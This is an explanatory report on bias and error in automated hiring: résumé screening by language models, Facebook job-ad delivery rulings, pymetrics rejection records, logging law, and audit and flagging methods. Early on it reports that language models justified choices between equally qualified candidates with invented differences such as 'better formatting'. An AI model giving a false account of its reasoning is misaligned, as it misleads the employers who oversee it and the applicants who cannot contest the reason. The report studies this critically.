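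The experiment probably overstates how well the models perform. When the researchers used anonymised real résumés from Reddit, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. Real candidates also rarely differ so neatly. One may have more experience and the other a better degree, and a recruiter has to decide which matters more.

Castleman and colleagues also read some of the reasons the models gave for choosing between equally qualified candidates. In some cases, the model said that the candidates were equally qualified and then cited a difference that didn't exist, such as "better formatting" in a résumé formatted much like the other. This is a serious problem for any employer that plans to have a language model write its explanations, because an invented reason would break the Dun & Bradstreet rule that explanations describe the method actually used, and the applicant would have no way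 of knowing that the reason was invented.

### From the test to a real employer

None of these experiments tested a vendor's finished product. Bone and colleagues gave their models lists of job titles, skills and degrees instead of full CVs, and acknowledge that their set-up may not resemble real use. An employer might add its own criteria, combine a language model with other software or remove names before scoring. The newest model tested dates from April 2026, and developers have released others since.

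A test that varies only names would show no gap if names were removed from applications, but that would not prove the system fair. Pymetrics's games contained no names, yet Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in its records. Other parts of an application, such as a graduation year or a gap in employment, can also reveal a trait.

A matched test can detect only the effect of what the researcher chose to vary. Suppose a researcher tested the employer in the running example with two CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, both in the two-column layout that its parser garbles. The parser would lose the same four years from each, both would score 0.47, and the test would show no difference. To detect the fault, the researcher would have to send the same CV in one column and in two. That would be easy, and a poor layout probably hurts some applicants' chances more than their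 name does, but no law requires anyone to test for the effect of layout.

Like an impact ratio, a clear test result doesn't identify the people who lost out. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 953 Black-named profiles while advancing the matching White-named profiles, but it did the reverse in 443 pairs. If quirks of particular names flip equally many pairs in each direction, they account for 443 of the 953 rejections and race accounts for the other 510, but the data don't show which rejections were due to race.

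A real applicant has even less evidence, because nobody has scored a matched application to compare with hers. The system's operator could produce that comparison by rescoring her application with the signals of race, sex and age neutralised. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes this method, but tested it on census and criminal-justice records, not CVs.

### Testing who sees a job advertisement

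People who never see a vacancy can't apply for it, so matched applications can't test advertising. Because the platform chooses the audience, researchers have to vary the job instead of the applicant and count who sees the advertisement.

The campaign group Global Witness tested job advertising on Facebook in 2022 and 2023. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid Facebook to show them with pictures and wording that didn't suggest either sex, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. It then got the audience figures from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

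MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of those who saw the advertisements for jobs that men typically do, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the advertisements for jobs that women typically do, such as preschool teacher. The group ran its experiments in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa and found similar patterns, according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

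Meta pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, but Global Witness's results concern delivery. An advertiser's targeting settings determine who may see an advertisement, and the platform's delivery software then selects which of those people see it. Delivery can be lopsided even if the employer wanted to reach everyone.

Facebook's better defence is that its system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most, as a spokesperson quoted by Global Witness said about an earlier British complaint. More men than women may well click on vacancies for mechanics, and more may be qualified for them. Comparing advertisements for mechanics and preschool teachers can't separate those causes from a stereotype in the software.

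A tighter test could separate them better by pairing two jobs with the same requirements but different workforces, such as driving jobs at two delivery companies, one employing mostly men and the other mostly women. If both advertisements ran at the same time, with the same budget and the same permitted audience, differences in qualifications could hardly explain a difference in who saw each one.

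Relevance is a weak defence to a woman who repairs cars. Software can withhold the vacancy from her because of what other women clicked on, and she can't correct its prediction by clicking on advertisements she never sees.

### The Dutch and French decisions

In 2023 Global Witness and two women's rights organisations, Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and Fondation des Femmes in France, took the results to the human rights and data protection authorities of both countries. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users.

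Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, summarises the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated showing job advertisements as a service, which brought it under Dutch equal treatment law. It held that Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove but did not. Meta had acknowledged that its algorithm could be using gender as data, and it did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute added that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

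The presumption made up for the complainants' lack of source code and internal records. They had only the audience figures that Facebook gives to any paying advertiser. They also didn't need to find a woman who had missed a vacancy. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the two sides are still arguing over which of 15,000 people the software scored.

On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, also found that the system treats Facebook users differently because of their sex and called this indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, Reuters adds. Meta rejected the ruling.

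Neither body could force Meta to change anything. The Dutch decision is not legally binding, although experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider its findings if the dispute went further. The decisions also offered nothing to the women who had missed the advertisements, and it is hard to see how they could, since nobody knows which women would have applied.

Legal pressure has achieved more in the United States. Meta changed how it delivers housing, employment and credit advertisements there after a series of discrimination lawsuits, Dotto reports, and a campaigner at Global Witness called it "outrageous" that the company hadn't done the same elsewhere. Even after those changes, an association of women truck drivers filed a charge with the EEOC in December 2022 on behalf of women and older people, alleging that Facebook still steered job advertisements away from them (Gupta Wessler's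 *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination against women* (2022)).

The method would be harder to repeat with screening systems. Anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook and see who received it, but a hiring vendor reports its scores only to its clients. An outside organisation can send matched applications to employers that use the software and count the replies, but to find out how the software affected those replies, it would need help from an employer, a vendor, or a regulator with the power to demand the records.

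## Records from screening systems in use

Outside testers rarely see a vendor's scores, but pymetrics gave four years of its records to Bommasani and colleagues, a group of university researchers. They analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information before publication but couldn't change or block the findings. Each applicant had the same ID at every employer, so the researchers could follow a person from one to the next.

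The records include the software's recommendations but not whom the employers then interviewed or hired. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the 0.5 cutoff and got "do not recommend". The researchers counted these as rejections, although clients used the results in different ways, and some preferred three or five grades to a yes or no. At the accounting firm EY, recruiters see one of three labels and can also open a report on each candidate's traits, so a recruiter there could disregard a bad label.

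### Race gaps that disappear in the total

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This is above the 0.8 threshold in American guidelines. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants also met the threshold.

But the guidelines are meant for individual jobs, so the researchers repeated the test for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) met both conditions. Without the correction, 136 positions met them.

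Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but that figure is the share of their applications.) Adverse impact on Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

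If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed.

Only 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm, because they could not count affected people who didn't state their race and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated theirs. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since applicants who state their race may do better or worse at the games than those who don't.

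pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises a more recent audit of the same games, with much better results. This 2025 bias audit for New York City's law used 2024 data. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any racial group, 59.0%, and every published impact ratio was above 0.9. The models may have improved since 2022. But this audit pooled all the jobs, and the older records also passed a pooled test. The figures also leave out 317,513 people whose race was unknown, about two-thirds of everyone assessed.

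### Rejected every time

The researchers also asked whether relying on one vendor leads to the same people being rejected everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which several of them co-wrote, had predicted that this becomes more common when different employers' systems share components.

Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got "do not recommend" all ten times. If every application had the same 41.8% chance of rejection, independently of the others, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418¹⁰, or about one in 6,100.

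| Positions applied to | People | Expected share rejected every time (simple product) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 522 | 0.016% | 4% |

The result for four applications is better evidence than the striking result for ten, because it covers roughly 3,600 people rather than about 21. In the records, 84% of applicants appear only once, so the data can't show whether they kept being rejected.

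The simple product exaggerates the contrast because some positions reject far more people than others. Suppose every decision is independent, but half of the applicants apply only to positions that reject 20% of people and the other half only to positions that reject 64%. The average rejection rate is 42%, so the simple product for ten applications is 0.017%. But people in the second half have a 1.2% chance of ten rejections, which makes the overall figure about 0.58%, more than 30 times as high.

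Bommasani and colleagues therefore used a better baseline. For each person, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions she actually applied to, then averaged the results over everyone who made the same number of applications:

baseline = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − *s*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of people, *s*ⱼ is the share of applicants recommended for position *j*, and the product covers the positions that person *i* applied to. This baseline treats one person's applications for three jobs as if three strangers had each applied for one. The actual rate of repeated rejection was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications.

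The baseline accounts for differences between jobs but not between applicants. If some applicants were poorly suited to all the jobs they applied for, careful employers that didn't use pymetrics would also have rejected them repeatedly. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the shared vendor.

Repeated rejections of Kline and colleagues' invented applicants matched the baseline, but the researchers had designed these applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ more, so some agreement between employers is to be expected. The pymetrics records therefore show that the same people tended to be rejected, but not how much of that the software caused.

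### One game session, many employers

Part of the pattern arose because twelve of the games were the same for every position, and applicants couldn't play them again during the 330 days in which pymetrics reused their results. An applicant who played while ill couldn't replace a bad result until that period ended.

The employers' models could still score her differently, because each weighted the same results differently. But 42 models were used by more than one company. If she applied to two companies that shared a model, she would get the same score from both, although she might reasonably think she had two separate chances. Few applicants in the data were in this position.

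Pymetrics disclosed the reuse, telling candidates that their profile "can be used to apply for any job within our ecosystem". Standard Chartered, a bank that uses the games, promises candidates a personal report to keep, while the bank checks their results against the role. But an applicant could learn from a report on her traits that she is cautious without learning that caution put her below one employer's cutoff, or that the same results will count at the next employer.

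The results can also outlast the company that collected them. Harver, another assessment company, bought pymetrics in 2022 and tells clients in *pymetrics for Game-Based Assessments* that candidates' results "carried over intact".

If a recruiter at one employer agrees to read her application despite the score, that helps only that application, because the stored results don't change. Playing the games again could help with every later application, but she needs the vendor's cooperation to do that.

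*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm. Suppose several firms rank the same candidates identically, and each hires the best one still available. Once the top candidates have taken jobs, those below them move up. In the running example, this would help the 140 applicants who passed the cutoff but went unread, but not the 800 below the cutoff, because a score of 0.47 stays below 0.50 however many other people find work.

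### How many applications are enough

The pymetrics models always produce the same output for the same game results, so the company could calculate how they would have assessed people for jobs those people never applied for. At the researchers' request, it ran a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models. It produced results for only 939 of the applicants because its infrastructure had changed over the years.

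None of the 939 people failed every model. The least successful passed 52 of the 495, or 11%. So some people whom pymetrics had never recommended would have passed elsewhere.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also tried a more realistic range. For each person, they took the models that had assessed her and added every model that shared at least one applicant with them. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's range and calculated how often people failed all of them. The rate first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

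The figure of 25 is an average over everyone, and the least successful applicants would need many more. If 25 models were drawn at random from all 495, the person who passed only 52 would have about a 6% chance of failing all 25. She would need about 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%. Passing a model would only put her application in front of a recruiter.

Applying more widely is the only remedy here that applicants can use without anyone's permission, but it works best with employers that use a different vendor. Applicants can't deliberately seek out those employers unless employers name the product they use, as Connecticut will require for some tools from October 2027.

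### Why wrongful rejections leave no trace

None of these results shows that pymetrics rejected people who would have done the job well, and employers' own records rarely show it either. If the employer in the running example hires one person, it will find out how well she works but learn nothing comparable about the other 999. Performance reviews eventually reveal a bad hire, but they don't cover a good candidate who was rejected and went to work elsewhere or stayed unemployed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is known only for the people selected.

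Software that learns from such records has the same limitation. Pymetrics compared a client's current employees with random people, most of whom had presumably never tried the job, rather than with people who had failed at it. A high score therefore meant that someone played the assessment games like the current staff, which may or may not predict good work.

The garbled CVs show how an error can persist. If the parser loses years of employment from every CV with two columns, few of those applicants will be hired. When the vendor retrains its model on the people who were hired, the training data will include hardly anyone whose success contradicts the low scores. The system could appear more accurate over time, since the employer checks it only against the people it let through.

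### Estimating what would have happened

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tried to work around the missing outcomes. They used records from a Fortune 500 company choosing applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, and compared its recruiters with two algorithms that made no real decisions.

The first algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

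score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30% and resembles many past candidates, so her bonus is 2 points. Another has a predicted chance of 27% and a bonus of 8 because her background is unusual. The first algorithm ignores the bonus and would interview the first applicant. The second algorithm adds it and would interview the second applicant, who scores 35 against 32. If she does well, the algorithm raises its predictions for people like her.

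| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired after interview | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm using predictions only | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with the uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms were far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. But the one that relied only on past results cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The other, which added an uncertainty bonus, had a hiring rate 5 percentage points lower but selected many more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews.

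Many of the people the algorithms chose had never had an interview, so these hiring rates are estimates. Li and colleagues approached the problem in three ways:

1. They looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. Those with high algorithm scores were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired.
2. They estimated outcomes for the others from interviewed applicants with similar characteristics. This produced the hiring rates in the table. It works only if the recruiters hadn't noticed something important that is missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw largely the same résumé information and never met the applicants.
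3. They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and that some recruiters were more lenient than others.

The third method comes closest to observing wrongly rejected people. Suppose applicants are randomly assigned to either a strict recruiter, who interviews 10 of every 100, or a lenient one, who interviews 20. The two groups of applicants should be equally good, so the lenient recruiter's 10 extra interviews show what happens to people the strict recruiter would have turned away. If the lenient recruiter's group produces two more hires per 100 applicants, about 20% of those extra people were good enough to hire.

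In the real data, applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. Among borderline applicants, those the second algorithm scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

An employer that replaces its recruiters with a single score cutoff loses the evidence that comes from lenient recruiters giving a chance to applicants whom others would reject. Everyone below the cutoff is rejected, unless the employer reviews some of the rejected files at random.

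An important limit of the study is that its main measure of quality is whether the company hired someone. If interviewers were prejudiced or wrong, the algorithms learned to predict their mistakes. Performance ratings and promotions were consistent with the main results, but the researchers had them for only a small group of employees.

### Candidates the résumé score missed

A field experiment gives more direct evidence that résumé scores miss capable people. For *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues worked with the recruitment platform micro1, which employs two of the researchers. They randomly divided 1,108 applicants for technical jobs, all of whom had completed an interview with an AI system, into two groups. Recruiters saw each applicant's résumé and its keyword score, and for one group they also saw a report on the AI interview.

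Hiring managers then interviewed the candidates on the recruiters' shortlists without knowing which group each came from. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. With only 140 people shortlisted, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The candidates chosen with the report had résumé scores 5.55 points lower on average, so recruiters who relied on the score were probably passing over some better candidates. The experiment can't show how many, because the other 968 applicants had no final interview.

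In a second experiment, Aka and colleagues invited 25,536 applicants for a junior programming job to take the AI interview, and 19,133 didn't complete it. Recruiters still received their applications and could shortlist them, but considered only people who had finished the interview. Judging by the applicants' backgrounds, those who didn't finish were about as likely to have passed as those who did. Many capable people may therefore have been excluded without anyone deciding to reject them.

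The researchers also checked the LinkedIn profiles of some applicants five months later. Among those who had completed the AI interview, 21% of those who failed had a new job, compared with 23% of those who passed. This suggests that failing the interview was a poor predictor of whether another employer would want an applicant. It doesn't show that the AI interview was wrong about those who failed, since the new job could have been of any kind.

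## What a screening system should log and flag

Whether an applicant can challenge a rejection depends heavily on the log, the record a system makes automatically as it runs. Bommasani and colleagues could trace repeated rejections because pymetrics had stored each applicant's results under an ID that stayed the same across employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the two sides still disagree about which of 15,000 people the software scored. Most existing laws specify how long employers must keep their records but not which records they must create.

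### What the law requires employers to keep

From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems, including hiring software, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the logs' purposes as identifying risks and substantial changes to the system and helping the vendor and the deployer monitor it. It does not list reconstructing what happened to one person.

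The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring systems, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that it gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A vendor could log every score, since a deployer can hardly monitor a scoring system without them, or it could log only errors and version changes and argue that this is enough.

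The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires vendors to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods must suit the system's purpose, and data protection law overrides them where it provides otherwise. Six months is shorter than the 330 days for which pymetrics reused its results, so a score could still be in use after the log of the session that produced it has been deleted. The sensible reading is that a log should be kept at least as long as the score is in use, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

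eCFR's *Preservation of records made or kept* requires US employers to keep hiring records for one year from the date of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later. The rule covers applications whether or not the employer formally rejected them, so it includes the 140 in the running example that nobody read. It almost certainly covers stored scores too. But it applies only to records that an employer "made or kept", so if the software never saved the ranked list the recruiter worked from, the employer has no list to preserve.

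Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends, including the applications and test papers of everyone else who sought the same position. This is valuable because it preserves the records of the people the applicant was compared with. But it helps only if she files before the year is up, and someone who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to file.

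Other federal recordkeeping duties are disappearing. Larger federal contractors have had to keep hiring records for two years and, where possible, identify each applicant's sex, race and ethnicity. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), a final Labor Department rule, repeals both duties effective 26 October 2026. The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the 0.8 threshold for impact ratios, also call for records that show how each selection procedure affects different groups. The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts and projects final action for November 2026. National Law Review found no final rule yet. According to Seyfarth, a separate proposal would remove the guidelines' recordkeeping provisions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed withdrawal has gone to the White House for review.

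In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the regular reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. This matters less to rejected applicants, because the main report counts employees rather than applicants. The proposal doesn't affect the agency's requests for records when it investigates a charge.

California, by contrast, has doubled the retention period in its civil rights rules from two years to four, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms that the four years apply to automated-decision data. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding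 Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines such data to include anything "resulting from" the system, which clearly covers scores and ranks. The rules also replaced "made or kept" with "created or received", so an employer can't easily argue that a vendor's score was never its own record.

| Rule | Minimum period | Does it cover scores? | Does it cover applicants nobody read? | Must the log show whether a recruiter opened the file? |
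|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Six months | Probably | Yes, if the system logs them | Not clearly |
| US federal rule | One year | Yes, if the employer made or kept a record | Yes | No |
| California | Four years | Yes | Yes | No |

These rules do little for people who never applied. California's rules on demographic records even exclude someone who sends an unsolicited résumé if the employer takes no action on it. Someone missed by a recruiter's database search would usually leave no trace.

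### The record of one non-selection

To reconstruct why one person did not advance, a reviewer needs more than any of these laws clearly demands:

| Item | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The file as received, and the fields the parser extracted | Whether the software lost or misread something |
| The versions of the parser, model and prompt | Whether a software change altered the result |
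| The employer's settings, such as keywords, weights and required answers | Whether the employer's criteria or the vendor's model caused the result |
| The score | How far the applicant was from passing |
| The rank, with the time | Whether she was below the point where the recruiter stopped |
| The cutoff and the pool of applicants at that time | Which standard she had to meet, and whom the system ranked above her |
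| Any earlier score the system reused, with its date | Whether an old test decided a new application |
| Whether a person opened the file, and when | Whether a human took any part |
| The final status, and who or what set it | Whether she was rejected or simply never reached |

The system should keep the extracted fields even when the employer still has the original CV, because vendors repair their parsers. If the employer takes a CV that the old parser garbled and runs it through the current version three months later, the program may extract all the jobs correctly, and the reviewer will wrongly conclude that nothing went wrong. With the saved fields, the reviewer can see that four years are missing, put them back, and rescore the application with the model that first assessed it.

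The system should also log the model version. An applicant rejected the week after a vendor switched models might have passed the week before, and no one could tell without the version number. The log should include the employer's settings too, because they are just as easy to lose. At Barcelona Activa, the analysts' keywords were lost because they were not recorded.

When someone opens a file, the system needs to log only the date and the user's role. That is enough to identify the files nobody opened, which no recruiter judged. Logging how long a file was open would add little, because someone who had it open for six minutes may have read it closely or been away from their desk. Timing every recruiter to the second would also amount to surveillance of the staff.

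Many HR systems would mark all 999 unsuccessful applicants in the example as "not selected". Four separate labels would be far more useful: failed a required question, scored below the cutoff, passed but unopened, and declined by a recruiter. The employer could then get the counts of 800, 140 and 59 without opening any files.

### Why a ranking needs the pool

A score can belong to one applicant, but a rank can't:

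rank = 1 + number of applicants in the pool with a higher score

Suppose an applicant ranks 55th on Monday. By Tuesday, six new applicants have scored higher than her, and she ranks 61st. That afternoon, the recruiter reads only the top 60 applications. A month later, she complains. Three of the people above her have since withdrawn and the employer has deleted their files, so when it reruns the ranking with the same model and the same scores, she comes 58th. It then appears that the recruiter must have read her application.

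The system should save the ordered list each time a recruiter opens it. The saved list needs only a random ID and a score for each applicant, not names or CVs. It should also preserve the order of applicants with equal scores, because dozens can tie on Eightfold's 11-value scale, and the tie-breaking rule then determines whose applications the recruiter reads.

Software that uses a language model to compare candidates in pairs, as in the experiments by Bone, Castleman and their colleagues, needs a fuller record because an applicant's result depends on whom she is compared with. The log has to include each pairing and its outcome.

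### When the same file gets different scores

A conventional scoring model gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with the extracted fields, the settings and the right model version can rerun it and check the log. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same CV and prompt can produce a score of 0.47 on one run and 0.52 on another. Operators can reduce this randomness, but they can't always remove it.

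If a model's output can vary between runs, a second run can't prove or disprove what the first produced. The system therefore has to save the model's full response at the time, the settings that control randomness, and the exact model version. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, recorded the model behind his experiment as "gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17". A log that gave only the product name could refer to several models. Asking the model a month later why it gave a score of 0.47 can't replace the saved response, because the model would write a new explanation that might have nothing to do with the original score.

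Repeated runs can still show how much luck was involved. If the garbled CV reaches the cutoff in four runs out of ten, the applicant had roughly a 40% chance of passing and happened to fail. Of 50 applicants in her position, about 20 would pass in any one round, but not always the same 20.

### Which cases to flag before a rejection is final

Logs help applicants who ask about a decision. A flag holds a case until a person has reviewed it, so it also helps applicants who don't know there is anything to ask about. The employer needs rules for choosing which cases to flag, because recruiters don't have time to review every applicant.

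#### Parsing failures and missing evidence

Some parsing failures are easy to detect. A program can check whether every year in a CV also appears in one of the extracted fields. If the text contains "2016–2020" and no extracted job covers those years, the parser has probably missed something. The check would raise some false alarms, for example over the date of a publication, but a recruiter could dismiss those in seconds. The system should also flag a long document that produces almost no fields.

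Because of the missing job, the software has no evidence that the applicant did that work, but this is not evidence that she can't do it. A model that counts absent experience as zero treats a lack of evidence as evidence of inability. Alsayed's experiment tested whether automated assessment could distinguish the two, using interview answers instead of CVs.

In one test of screening systems, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 540 answers to interview questions in software engineering, customer support and operations. For each scenario, some answers showed competence, some showed poor practice, and some left out what an assessor would need to know. Each came in three wordings. The systems could advance the candidate, reject them, or defer.

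One system averaged scores from 1 to 4, advancing candidates at 3.0 or above and rejecting them at 1.5 or below. Another labelled the evidence on each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient. A stricter version also checked that the passages quoted as evidence appeared in the answer. It rejected a candidate only on verified negative evidence, advanced one only with positive evidence on all three criteria, and deferred the rest. The strictest version added a stability check: unless three wordings of the same answer were all advanced or all rejected, it deferred all three.

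The final test used 216 of the answers:

| System | Answers decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 154 (71%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence labels | 200 (93%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Evidence labels and quotation check | 195 (90%) | 8 (4.1%) |
| All of these plus the stability check | 184 (85%) | 7 (3.8%) |

The evidence labels did not make the decisions more accurate. The plain average had the lowest rate of disagreement, partly because it deferred 62 answers, which avoided many difficult ones. The counts are small, and the reference decisions came mostly from AI-assisted labelling, so the test measures agreement between models more than correctness. Seven of the nine disagreements under the evidence labels involved answers written to leave out necessary information. That gives some support for flagging missing evidence, but not for choosing Alsayed's full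 procedure over a simpler one.

Deferring a case is useful only if a person then reviews it or asks the applicant for the missing information, rather than treating the deferral as a rejection.

#### Scores near the cutoff and scores that vary

Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly indistinguishable, yet a cutoff of 0.50 rejects one and passes the other. To decide how close to the cutoff a score must be for review, an employer can measure how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. If repeated runs on the same file typically differ by 0.03, a score of 0.47 is too close to call. This flag would catch the garbled CV only by luck. If the lost job had lowered her score by 0.20, only the parsing check would have caught the error.

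Alsayed's stability check tested whether wording alone changed the result. Early in his study, he could compare 27 sets of answers, each with three wordings that meant the same thing and should have received the same result. The averaging system treated all three wordings alike in 23 sets, and the system with evidence labels did so in 25. In one set, about duplicate orders in a computer system, the system with evidence labels advanced one wording and failed the other two.

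The stability check looks wasteful as a filter. In the final test it deferred 11 more answers, and the original decisions on ten of them had agreed with the reference. All ten came from sets in which two wordings advanced and the third was already deferred, so the check held back two apparently good answers in each set because of one doubtful one. The check looks somewhat better as a way to choose cases for human review. In an earlier round of 216 answers, 11 of the 26 decisions it held back (42%) disagreed with the reference, compared with 13.5% of all decisions before the check. In the final test the figures were 9% and 4%, but the 9% is only one answer of 11.

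A real applicant submits only one version of her CV, so an employer testing whether wording affects the result would need another model to reword it, and the rewording could change its meaning. Running the unaltered file several times is simpler and detects randomness in the model, but it wouldn't detect a bias against a particular way of writing.

#### Scores that shift with a protected trait

The last flag looks for applicants who would have passed if they had seemed to belong to another group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* gives a simple rule for this. The system scores the application as submitted, then again with the signals of race, sex or age set to the same baseline for everyone:

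shift = score as submitted − score with the signals neutralised

The system flags a case if its two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. A large difference between the scores doesn't trigger a flag on its own, since someone far below the cutoff may fail with either score.

Barach, who wrote the paper, tried this on American census records. He trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and treated that prediction as a decision to advance. The model used sex, race and whether a person was 40 or over, along with education, working hours and type of employment. Neutralising sex, race and age changed the outcome for 8.0% of the 14,653 people in the test. About 130 people, or 0.9% of the total, had been wrongly held back. The other 7.1% had advanced but would have been rejected with those traits neutralised. One rejected woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 when her sex, race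 and age no longer counted.

Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people held back, compared with 6% for a random review of the same size. In the targeted review, an employer would read about 730 files and find about 73 of the 130 people. But it could instead use the two scores to find every rejection that would have become a pass, and review only those 130 files.

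This evidence is limited because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose outcome changes in his test, then measures how well the test finds such people. The test was therefore bound to do well, and the result doesn't show that the 130 were better candidates than those who advanced.

An employer that can't run the test could still catch many of the changed decisions by reviewing near misses, although this wouldn't show what caused the changes. In the same paper, Barach measured how well different signals rank changed decisions above unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The size of the shift scored 0.963, closeness to the cutoff 0.883, and membership of a disadvantaged group 0.672.

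Neutralising the signals doesn't make a system fair. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8, because education and working hours also differ between the sexes. CVs would be harder to neutralise than census records, which have a column for sex, because a CV may instead suggest it through a first name, a netball club or a two-year gap. Somebody has to decide which of these signals to neutralise, and the test can't detect the influence of any they leave out.

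### A random check of rejected files

Flags catch only the faults that someone thought to look for. To find the others, an employer has to review a random sample of rejected files. Suppose the employer in the running example samples 80 of the 800 applicants below the cutoff, and its recruiters judge 12 of them qualified. That is 15% of the sample, which suggests that about 120 of the 800 are qualified.

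Another draw of 80 would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the likely range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.15, *n* is 80, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 9% to 24%, or roughly 70 to 195 people. The range is wide, but even at its lower end, the cutoff removed dozens of qualified applicants for a single job.

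A smaller check gives a much less precise estimate. If the employer reviewed 20 files and found three qualified people, the estimate would again be 15%, but the interval would run from 5% to 36%. A small employer would do better to combine the checks from several similar vacancies. Finding no qualified applicants in a sample of 80 wouldn't prove that the cutoff is perfect, because there could still be about 30 among the 800.

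The reviewers should not know which files the software rejected, since a low score may lead them to look for reasons to agree with it. The employer can hide the scores and mix in some files that passed, which also provides a comparison. If recruiters find 15% of the rejected files and 80% of the passed files qualified, the cutoff separates people fairly well, though it still rejects some qualified people. The cutoff hardly separates them if the figures are 15% and 20%.

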